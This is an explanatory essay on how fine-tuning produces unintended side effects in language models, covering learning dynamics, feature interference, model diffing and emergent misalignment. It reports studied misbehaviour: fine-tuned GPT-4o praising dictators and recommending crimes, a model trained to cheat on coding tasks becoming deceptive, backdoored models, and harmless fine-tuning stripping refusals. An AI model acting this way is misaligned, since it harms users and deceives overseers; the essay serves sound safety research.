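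$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's probabilities and the wanted answer. If the model gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.1, the gap is 0.9. At 0.99 the gap is only 0.01, so an example the model has already learned has little effect. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares the two inputs by multiplying the gradients of the model's raw output scores. For a model with a single matrix, it is $h \cdot h'$ for each score, and for a deeper model it adds up the products from every layer. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts a weighted average because the probabilities must add up to one.

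Ren illustrates the formula with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the classifier gave an image of a 9 a higher probability of being a 4, while its prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed. The kernel changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable after about 30 passes through the data.

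The language-model experiments used two public collections of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, and models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the models on 5,000 preferred answers and tracked 14 types of answer to 500 of the same prompts. Rephrased versions of a trained answer first became more probable, then less. Scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less probable throughout. Ren attributes the reversal to two opposing effects: training on an answer makes similar answers more probable, but the trained answer's own rise in probability makes all others less probable. As the gap between the model's predictions and the trained answer shrinks, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. A side effect can therefore change direction within one training run, so a forecast from the first step could have the wrong sign by the end.

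Ren and Sutherland also suggest a possible explanation for one kind of invented answer, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the answer it was trained to give to question B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. To simplify the problem, it follows only the first token of the answer, because the later tokens depend heavily on it.

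Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), use pairs of answers to train a model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one training step pushes down the raw score of the last. With a step size of one, the step lowers that score by 0.99 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. Only the top answer has become more likely, and the second has lost 6 percentage points although the step did not target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why DPO can eventually make even the preferred answers less likely.

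### What builds up over many examples

Fine-tuning uses hundreds or thousands of examples, and their effects on an unrelated behaviour add up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64. If both factors in the side-effect formula were random overlaps like this, their product would be about 1/4,096 of its value for identical inputs and behaviours, and its sign would vary from example to example.

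When training examples push a behaviour up or down at random, their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of examples. If 10,000 examples each move the behaviour by 0.01, the total is typically about 1 when the directions are random, but 100 when they are all the same. A small push that all the examples share can therefore outweigh much larger pushes whose direction varies randomly between examples.

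Fine-tuning examples can share a trait other than their subject. The conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote covered many topics, but every reply was warm. If a model's directions for warmth overlap with its directions for agreeing with the user, the effect of that overlap builds up with each example, while the effects of the various topics partly cancel. This would explain why the same conversations in a cold style did little harm, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure the overlaps. It also fits the results from Krishna and colleagues, whose better predictors, answer length and label balance, are properties of the whole dataset.

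In Ren's experiments with synthetic data, the combined effect of neighbouring examples at first outweighed an example's own label. A small network learned to sort points into three classes, and some points had labels that did not fit their position. The network first moved its prediction for such a point towards the class of its neighbours, because their correct labels all pushed the prediction in that direction. The prediction moved towards the point's own label only after the network had learned the neighbours and its errors on them had shrunk.

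### Where the first-order picture fails

The calculation treats activations and slopes as fixed, but every step changes them. Ren leaves out the higher-order terms, arguing that they are small over one or a few steps, and assumes only that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable. Research on language models gives this some support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure remains stable, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* shows that when a penalty keeps the weights close to their original values, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the kernel. The approximation should therefore work best when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. It works less well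 when training lowers the probability of answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to errors that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves sharply, and a calculation based only on slopes misses that curvature.

The formula implies that one-step influence is symmetric, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves. If a step on example A lowers the loss on example B, an equal step on B from the same starting weights lowers the loss on A by the same amount. Krishna and colleagues, however, found that training on code helped with mathematics but not the reverse. A one-way effect must come from later steps, from steps of different sizes, or from the difference between loss and accuracy.

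The formula also fails for adaptive optimisers. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's slope by a running estimate of that slope's usual size. On the first step, all weights with a non-zero slope therefore move about equally far. If the training input has activations (1, 0.01) and an unrelated input has (0, 1), plain gradient descent changes the output on the unrelated input by 1% as much as the output on the training input, while Adam's first step changes it by 99% as much. Later steps use averages over many batches, which usually makes the distortion less extreme. Ren's analysis leaves out both Adam and momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward.

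Neurons respond non-linearly, so the side effects of separate updates do not simply add up. Take a ReLU neuron whose input is −1, and two updates that each raise the input by 0.8. Either update alone leaves the neuron's output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.6. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) derive a general form of this interaction for smooth activation functions in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*. The combined effect contains a term proportional to the product of the changes the two updates make at each neuron, and this term generally remains even when the updates are perpendicular.

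### A theory of interference during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues try to explain why narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's general abilities. When they compare two simple updates, they get an output overlap multiplied by an input overlap, as in the side-effect formula. But their main claim is that fine-tuning changes these overlaps.

Their argument extends results from toy models of superposition. Because features are sparse in varied pre-training text, the model does best to keep their directions nearly perpendicular. In a narrow dataset, some features occur together almost all the time. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be two perpendicular features of this kind. The narrow data never require the model to tell them apart, so it can replace them with one merged direction, $(f_a + f_b)/\sqrt{2}$, which carries their joint signal and frees a dimension for other features. When ordinary text later activates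 $f_a$ alone, the merged direction returns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f_a + \tfrac{1}{2} f_b.$$

Half of the true signal is gone, and $f_b$ appears at half strength although it is absent from the text. Chen and colleagues call this a ghost signal.

A ghost signal changes the model's top choice for the next token only if it is large enough to overcome the right token's lead in score over a wrong one. If the lead is 2, a push of 1.9 leaves the top choice unchanged, but a push of 2.1 changes it. Interference can therefore build up unnoticed before a behaviour fails. Rare tokens often have narrow leads, so they should fail early, and their replacements should tend to be related to the fine-tuning data.

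The merging step is the weakest part of the theory. In the toy models, merging happens when a network learns from scratch to reconstruct its input, whereas fine-tuning starts with a trained model and trains it to predict tokens, often for a short time. Chen and colleagues also assume an idealised weight matrix with one row for each feature. And if fine-tuning mostly amplifies existing directions, as the kernel measurements suggest, merging may be uncommon.

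They tested the theory on language models by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 14 tasks and averaging each model's accuracy over 44 general benchmarks. They compared ordinary training with training that uses a loss penalising shifts in the right token's lead over its competitors. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also counted lost leads, cases where the right token led a competitor before fine-tuning but trailed it afterwards.

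| Fine-tuning task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Lost leads, ordinary training | Lost leads, with penalty | General accuracy, ordinary training | General accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 5.70 million | 4.31 million | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics | 2.32 million | 1.55 million | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| Code | 1.94 million | 1.37 million | 60.8% | 66.7% |

General accuracy was better when fewer leads were lost, which supports the part of the theory about leads. This does not show that features merged, because Chen and colleagues counted tokens and did not measure the overlaps between features. The counts are also hard to reconcile. The original model trailed in 18.6 million cases, and fine-tuning on mathematics added 2.3 million and repaired 5.7 million. That should leave about 15.1 million, but the paper lists 4.4 million. The totals may cover different sets of competing tokens.

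All the ordinary runs also included general data, so training on narrow data alone would probably do more damage. The damage also depended on the model. Mistral-7B averaged 52.7% on the general benchmarks after training on entailment and 39.1% after training on mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B scored about 67% after either. Chen and colleagues do not explain this difference in terms of the two models' features.

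### Forgetting at the level of features

Two other studies from 2026 follow individual features as a network learns one task after another. Both depend mainly on toy models, where the experimenters know the features in advance.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse a model that stores each feature $i$ as a vector $\phi_i$ and reads the stored features with a weight vector $w$ to make a prediction $\hat{y}$. When it trains on a new task with correct answers $y$, the average change in a feature's vector works out as

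$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)\, f_i\big]\, w,$$

where $f_i$ is how active the feature is and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the new task's data. A feature that is never active in the new task does not move, so the best case is a new task that uses entirely different features. The worst case is a task that uses the same features in a conflicting way, such as one in which a feature that used to count towards "yes" now counts towards "no". Even inactive features can fade if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

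This best case agrees with the side-effect formula because the toy model receives its features separately, so two inputs with no features in common have an overlap of exactly zero. In a language model, features may already overlap in the activations each layer receives, so training on a new task can disturb features that the task never activates.

Masip and colleagues also separate two ways to lose a feature. They measure how much of the space a feature has to itself by its capacity,

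$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}.$$

In the three-concept example, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, so the three capacities add up to exactly two dimensions. If training rotates one feature towards another, both lose capacity, and later layers cannot recover the information lost to the overlap. Retraining the later weights can restore the behaviour if the feature has kept its full capacity and those weights have stopped reading it correctly. The result from Cao and colleagues looks more like this second case, since their fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests after they had stopped refusing.

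Experiments with the toy model supported the analysis and showed that greater depth made forgetting worse. Masip and colleagues then traced features in a vision transformer, an image model, as it learned the classes of a standard image dataset in stages. They did not test a language model.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, asked whether features that overlap more are forgotten more. They generated artificial data from known features and trained a small network on a series of tasks. At intervals, they fed the network each feature alone and measured the length of the resulting activation vector (the feature's strength) and how closely the other features' vectors aligned with it (the feature's overlap). They then fitted an equation for how strength changed over time.

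The largest losses occurred in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, especially soon after those features first appeared in training. Strong features were largely preserved even when they shared their directions with many others. The first-order formula suggests that this is because a loss of 0.5 removes most of a feature with strength 0.6 but only a tenth of one with strength 5. On this evidence, a map of overlaps would predict side effects poorly unless it also recorded how strongly the model represents each feature.

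The network also kept training on stored examples from earlier tasks, a technique called replay. Fine-tuning without such examples might do more damage to strong features too. The fitted equation describes a correlation, since Wasilewski and colleagues did not directly change a feature's strength or overlap. Repeating the measurements in a language model would first require a way to identify its features, whereas the artificial data was designed so that the features were already known.

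## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning might build new internal mechanisms for a task, or change when and how strongly a model uses the ones it already has. Adding a mechanism that nothing else depends on could leave other behaviour unchanged, apart from interference between overlapping directions. An existing mechanism usually serves several behaviours, so changing it can affect all of them. This may be why the warm models from Ibrahim and colleagues also agreed more with mistaken users. Researchers try to tell which kind of change has happened by model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning.

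### The wrapper experiments

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) started with small models whose abilities they knew in advance. In the main experiment, they trained a transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Markers at the start of each string gave the task, such as counting, and the letter to count. In one version, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples were for the letter *a* and one was for *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*.

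In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the number of *b*s by counting the *a*s, as it had always done, and adding one. Models with little earlier practice on *b* took this shortcut. They did well on new strings that followed the pattern but badly on others. They also stopped giving the right count for *a*, so from their outputs alone, fine-tuning appeared to have overwritten the old ability.

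The models still had the old ability. Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of *a* and made the model correspondingly worse at the new task. They call such a small, local change a "wrapper" over an intact capability. Linear probes on the residual stream could also recover the number of *a*s in models that no longer output it, except when a higher learning rate was combined with little practice on *b*.

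They also measured how fast the old behaviour came back with further training. Models that had practised *b* before fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 steps to count *a* well again, and models with little practice on *b* needed about 3,000. A control model that had first learned to count *b* took 4,500 steps to learn *a*, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Compared with the control, the models with practice therefore had a large advantage, and those with little practice, which relied on the shortcut, had a modest one.

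In a second set-up, Jain and colleagues used a tool called Tracr to write a counting program directly into a transformer's weights, so they knew which letters its attention should pick out. After fine-tuning on *b*, the model mostly kept attending to *a*. Its attention changed only when they used the higher learning rate and left the shortcut out of the data.

They also tested the idea on more natural text, using models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, and one method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of training on twists again, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate. A control model that had never seen twists went from 12% to 31% over the same number of steps. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was probably measured on about 16 stories, which would make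 the gap between the fine-tuned and control models at 30 steps two to four stories. The loss curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

If safety training is also a wrapper, harmless fine-tuning could remove it without teaching the model anything harmful, as Jain and colleagues warned. Later results from Cao and colleagues fit this, since their models could still distinguish harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them. But the shortcut in the toy-model experiments made it unusually easy to reuse the old mechanism, and fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no shortcut did change the model's computation. The experiments suggest that fine-tuning reuses an old mechanism when that is the quickest way to lower the loss. This is probably common in large language models because they have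 so many abilities, but experiments on a toy model cannot measure how often it happens in them.

### Reused neurons in language models

Shone and Dunlap looked for reuse in open language models by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning, so this comparison needs no additional network or labelled examples. They chose models that researchers had trained to have a known problem. Some had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples. A third group had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, which means learning it from another model's outputs that seemed unrelated to the trait.

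Researchers have found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in pretraining. They also traced the trained behaviour to particular neurons and built auditing methods that find it from the weights. Similarly, most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

When fine-tuning reuses a neuron, any side effects depend partly on which of its weights change. The weights $w_j$ determine which inputs activate neuron $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Suppose a developer trains a model to praise a product, and the model already has a neuron that makes praise more likely. Changing $w_j$ might make that neuron activate whenever the product's name appears. The neuron would then have its old effect in a new context, and might also activate on similar names. Changing $v_j$ would alter what the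 neuron contributes in every context that already activated it, including book reviews and letters of recommendation. Training can also leave the neuron's weights unchanged but alter an earlier layer so that the neuron activates more often.

A description of the original neuron therefore gives the developer a good idea of what the fine-tuned model will produce more of, but the developer would still have to find out where. It is unclear how well the result carries over to ordinary fine-tuning. Training on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, while training on many subjects at once, with general text mixed in, may spread the change over far more neurons.

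### Latents that drift while activations hardly move

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used sparse autoencoders for a similar comparison on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy was trained on 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each. The autoencoders came from the original model and stayed fixed, so each latent had the same definition before and after fine-tuning.

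The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chopra compared the activations on held-out examples before and after training, and then compared the latents computed from them. These are the values at the end of training for the largest dictionary, with about 262,000 latents:

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
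|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the concepts represented by the activations change a lot even though the activations appear stable, but the numbers don't establish this.

Activations with a similarity of 0.960 can still differ substantially. If two vectors of equal length have this similarity, the difference between them is about 28% as long as either one. A component shared by all the activations can also raise the similarity. For example, the activations (5, 1, 0) before training and (5, 0, 1) after it have a similarity of 0.96, but subtracting the shared part (5, 0, 0) leaves two vectors at right angles. The autoencoders subtract a constant vector before computing the latents, but the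 comparison of raw activations does not, so the two columns measure somewhat different things.

The latents can also exaggerate a change. In these autoencoders, a latent is zero unless its weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. Suppose six latents each have a threshold of 1. Before fine-tuning, four have a sum of 1.05 and two have a sum of 0.95, so four are active. Fine-tuning then lowers two of the active ones to 0.95 and raises the two inactive ones to 1.05. The weighted sums before and after fine-tuning have a similarity of 0.997, but the latents have a similarity of only 0.5.

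An obvious check is to add random vectors to the original activations, each the same length as the change fine-tuning made, and measure how far the latents move. If their similarity also fell to about 0.56, we could learn little about fine-tuning from the drop. Chopra reports no such control. Random vectors might be too easy a comparison, because they spread over all 1,152 dimensions and so hardly affect any single latent. A fairer control would also include changes that resemble the ordinary differences between texts.

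The study also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations a typical distance along each, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model used short descriptions of these latents to sort them into seven categories. At layer 22, code was the largest category after training on either MultiNLI (40%) or mathematics (25%), although neither task involves programming. At layer 7, half the latents disturbed by mathematics training were "collateral", meaning they represented trivia or other matters with no clear link to the task.

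These shares are based on very few latents, because Chopra kept only the ten that switched most often for each unusual direction. The 40% for code is four latents out of ten, and the 25% is five out of twenty. Chopra does not say how common code and trivia are in the whole dictionary, so we can't tell whether four out of ten is more than would be expected by chance. The shares also depend on the size of the dictionary. After training on tool calling, the collateral share at layer 22 fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest.

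Another claim, that safety training mainly changes early layers, seems to be an artifact of the method. The evidence is that training on refusals disturbed 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other tasks disturbed at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. But each flagged direction accounts for ten latents, so the refusal totals show only that Chopra flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

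The study also did not test whether the model trained on MultiNLI had become worse at code, so it does not show whether the disturbed code feature had a side effect on the model's behavior. One author ran these experiments on one small model. The results are a reason to look for unintended changes with sparse autoencoders, but they are not much evidence about how large those changes are or how unrelated they are to the fine-tuning task.

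### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

The training method may also affect how much of a model's original internal structure remains. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same original models on the same mathematics data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used complete worked solutions, while reinforcement learning gave the models feedback only on whether their final answers were right. The accuracies below are percentages.

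| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Common-sense questions | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |

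Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half its accuracy on common-sense questions after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, but almost none after reinforcement learning, which also improved its mathematics slightly more. Some of these changes may reflect the form of the models' answers more than their knowledge. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on the common-sense test before fine-tuning, about what guessing would give with five options per question.

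To compare the internals, Shi and colleagues trained sparse crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models at once and uses one dictionary for both, but gives each latent a separate direction for each model. For latent $k$, they compared the sizes of its two directions,

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{original}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1},$$

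where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A latent that serves both models equally has $r_k = 0.5$. A value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses it, and a value near 0 that only the original does.

Most latents were close to 0.5 after either kind of training, which again suggests that fine-tuning mainly reuses what the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning produced many latents above 0.8, some close to 1, and left a noticeable number near 0. Reinforcement learning produced few latents at either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a crosscoder that covered all three models, and in a model from the Llama family.

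The crosscoder may overstate how much is new. Its training penalises the length of each model's direction, which can shrink a short direction to nothing and make a feature that is only weaker in one model look absent from it. Shi and colleagues' claim about timing is less certain. They report that the 50 most distinctive latents settled early in supervised fine-tuning but kept changing during reinforcement learning. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each stage, and they note that latents from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

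Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind the gains on other subjects. For five general tests, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and looked for latents that were much more active in the second model. Fifty latents in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B met this condition on all five tests. When they switched these latents off in the trained models, 14% to 46% of the previously correct answers became wrong. When they forced the same latents to a high value in the original models, 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers became right.

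The choice of questions makes these effects hard to interpret. The trained model initially got every question right and the original model got every one wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. On a question with four options, a model that switches from its wrong answer to another at random will be right a third of the time. The gains for Qwen3-4B on two of the four-option tests were 33% and 36%. The 56% gain for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ is well above a third, so the latents probably do something useful there. The same intervention on randomly chosen latents would show how much they contribute, but the main results include no such comparison.

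### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared weights instead of features. It counted how many weights in publicly released models were the same before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning or training on preferences, but only 6% to 15% did through supervised fine-tuning.

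The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in every layer, and the changes had nearly full rank, over 99% of the maximum on average. LoRA, by contrast, can change every weight in a matrix, but only in a low-rank pattern. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training on only the changed weights and froze the rest, they got almost the same model, with equal or better test results. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

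Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have fewer side effects because it changes fewer weights, but two details of their study complicate this explanation. First, the training data had more effect than the algorithm on how many weights changed. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while training on preferences with unfamiliar data left fewer than 8% unchanged. Second, the study counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001 in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so small changes could go uncounted.

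Rounding accounts for much of the effect. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but that about 99% are also unchanged after the step once they are rounded to bfloat16. A change has to be larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight to survive rounding. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, while one step at a typical learning rate moves the weight by about 0.000003. Some 13 steps in the same direction would have to build up in a more precise copy of the weight before the model computed with a different number. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses higher learning rates, so its changes show sooner. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite an earlier finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses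 32-bit numbers throughout.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding amplifies the sparsity of the visible changes but does not cause the underlying bias in where they occur. It found that reinforcement learning changes a matrix's principal weights, those most important to its strongest directions, less often than expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning are almost at right angles in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because two runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions.

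### Why a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot

The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is a poor guide to how the model's behavior will change. Even if only 5% of the weights in a matrix with 4,096 columns change, each row has about 205 changed weights on average, so every output of the matrix can change.

Small changes to many weights can add up to a large effect, so the size of the changes is not a safe guide to their effect either. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations, each either 1 or −1, and every weight changes by 0.001. If the changes have random signs, the output typically moves by 0.064. If each change has the same sign as its activation, the output moves by 4.1. Gradient descent aligns the changes this way on the training examples and on other inputs that resemble them. A later threshold can then turn a modest shift into a different behaviour,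 as when a slightly lower refusal score makes a model comply. In the wrapper experiments, 5 to 15 neurons determined which of two letters a model could count.

A more direct approach is to measure how far the model's outputs have moved. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities $p_0(y)$ that the original model gives to possible answers with the new probabilities $p(y)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \parallel p) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}.$$

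If a model moves from an even split between two answers to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. If it moves only to 55% and 45%, the divergence is 0.005.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, and reinforcement learning forgot less because it tended to stay closer to the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

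The relationship was much weaker when *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested it across several language models, methods and datasets. The correlation was 0.52, so divergence explained only 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The paper did find that models forgot less after supervised fine-tuning on answers produced during reinforcement learning. This agrees with what Mukherjee and colleagues saw in the weights, and it fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which training on answers that are already probable under the model changes it little.

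KL divergence can be measured without knowing a model's internals, but it reduces the change to one number, so it cannot show which abilities got worse. It can also miss a side effect that is rare or slight. For example, the goblin metaphors in the answers of OpenAI's models would barely have changed an average over all the answers.

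## Emergent misalignment, one side effect traced to internal features

Emergent misalignment is the side effect that researchers have traced furthest inside a model. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for enslaving humans.

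How often this happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives rates of 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. In the usual scoring, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers changes the rate substantially, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

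Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, fine-tuning on secure answers to the same kind of request did not make the model misaligned. In the other, the code was still insecure, but the users said they needed it for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared even though the answers were nearly identical to the original insecure ones, so the code alone cannot explain the effect.

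### From 2.1 million latents to ten

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), first showed that training data doesn't have to be code to produce the effect. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In every subject, training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

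They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They used pretraining text for this, because they expected the representations behind such broad effects to form in pretraining. With the autoencoder fixed, they compared the models as follows:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and computed how much each latent's average activation had changed.
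2. They ranked the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. For the most effective ones they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and they kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten latents to see whether the harmful answers stopped, and read the texts on which each latent was most active.

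The most influential latent was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this latent alone separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Many of the other nine latents related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

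The steering step was essential because the size of a latent's increase was a poor guide to its influence. The toxic persona latent ranked only tenth by size of increase, and another of the ten most influential latents ranked 573rd. The toxic persona latent also explained only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, and none of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single latent.

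A developer working from a description of the training task would not have found this latent. They would probably have listed Python, security flaws and perhaps carelessness as the concepts involved, then searched the dictionary for latents about programming. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes flawed code more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also makes the model more likely to recommend crimes.

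Experiments with reinforcement learning gave some support to this idea. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This model also became misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. A grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had a representation of the broader behaviour. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a character called "AntiGPT" in their reasoning.

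### Early warning and recovery

To see whether the latent could give an early warning, Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were incorrect. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active with only 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also became more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

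This is useful to a developer who suspects that some training data are bad, but it cannot predict the problem before fine-tuning, because the latent has to be measured in the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues had also used prompts they knew would reveal the misbehaviour to find the latent. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A developer without those prompts could have read the 100 descriptions and picked out the worrying ones, but could not have run the steering test that showed which latents mattered.

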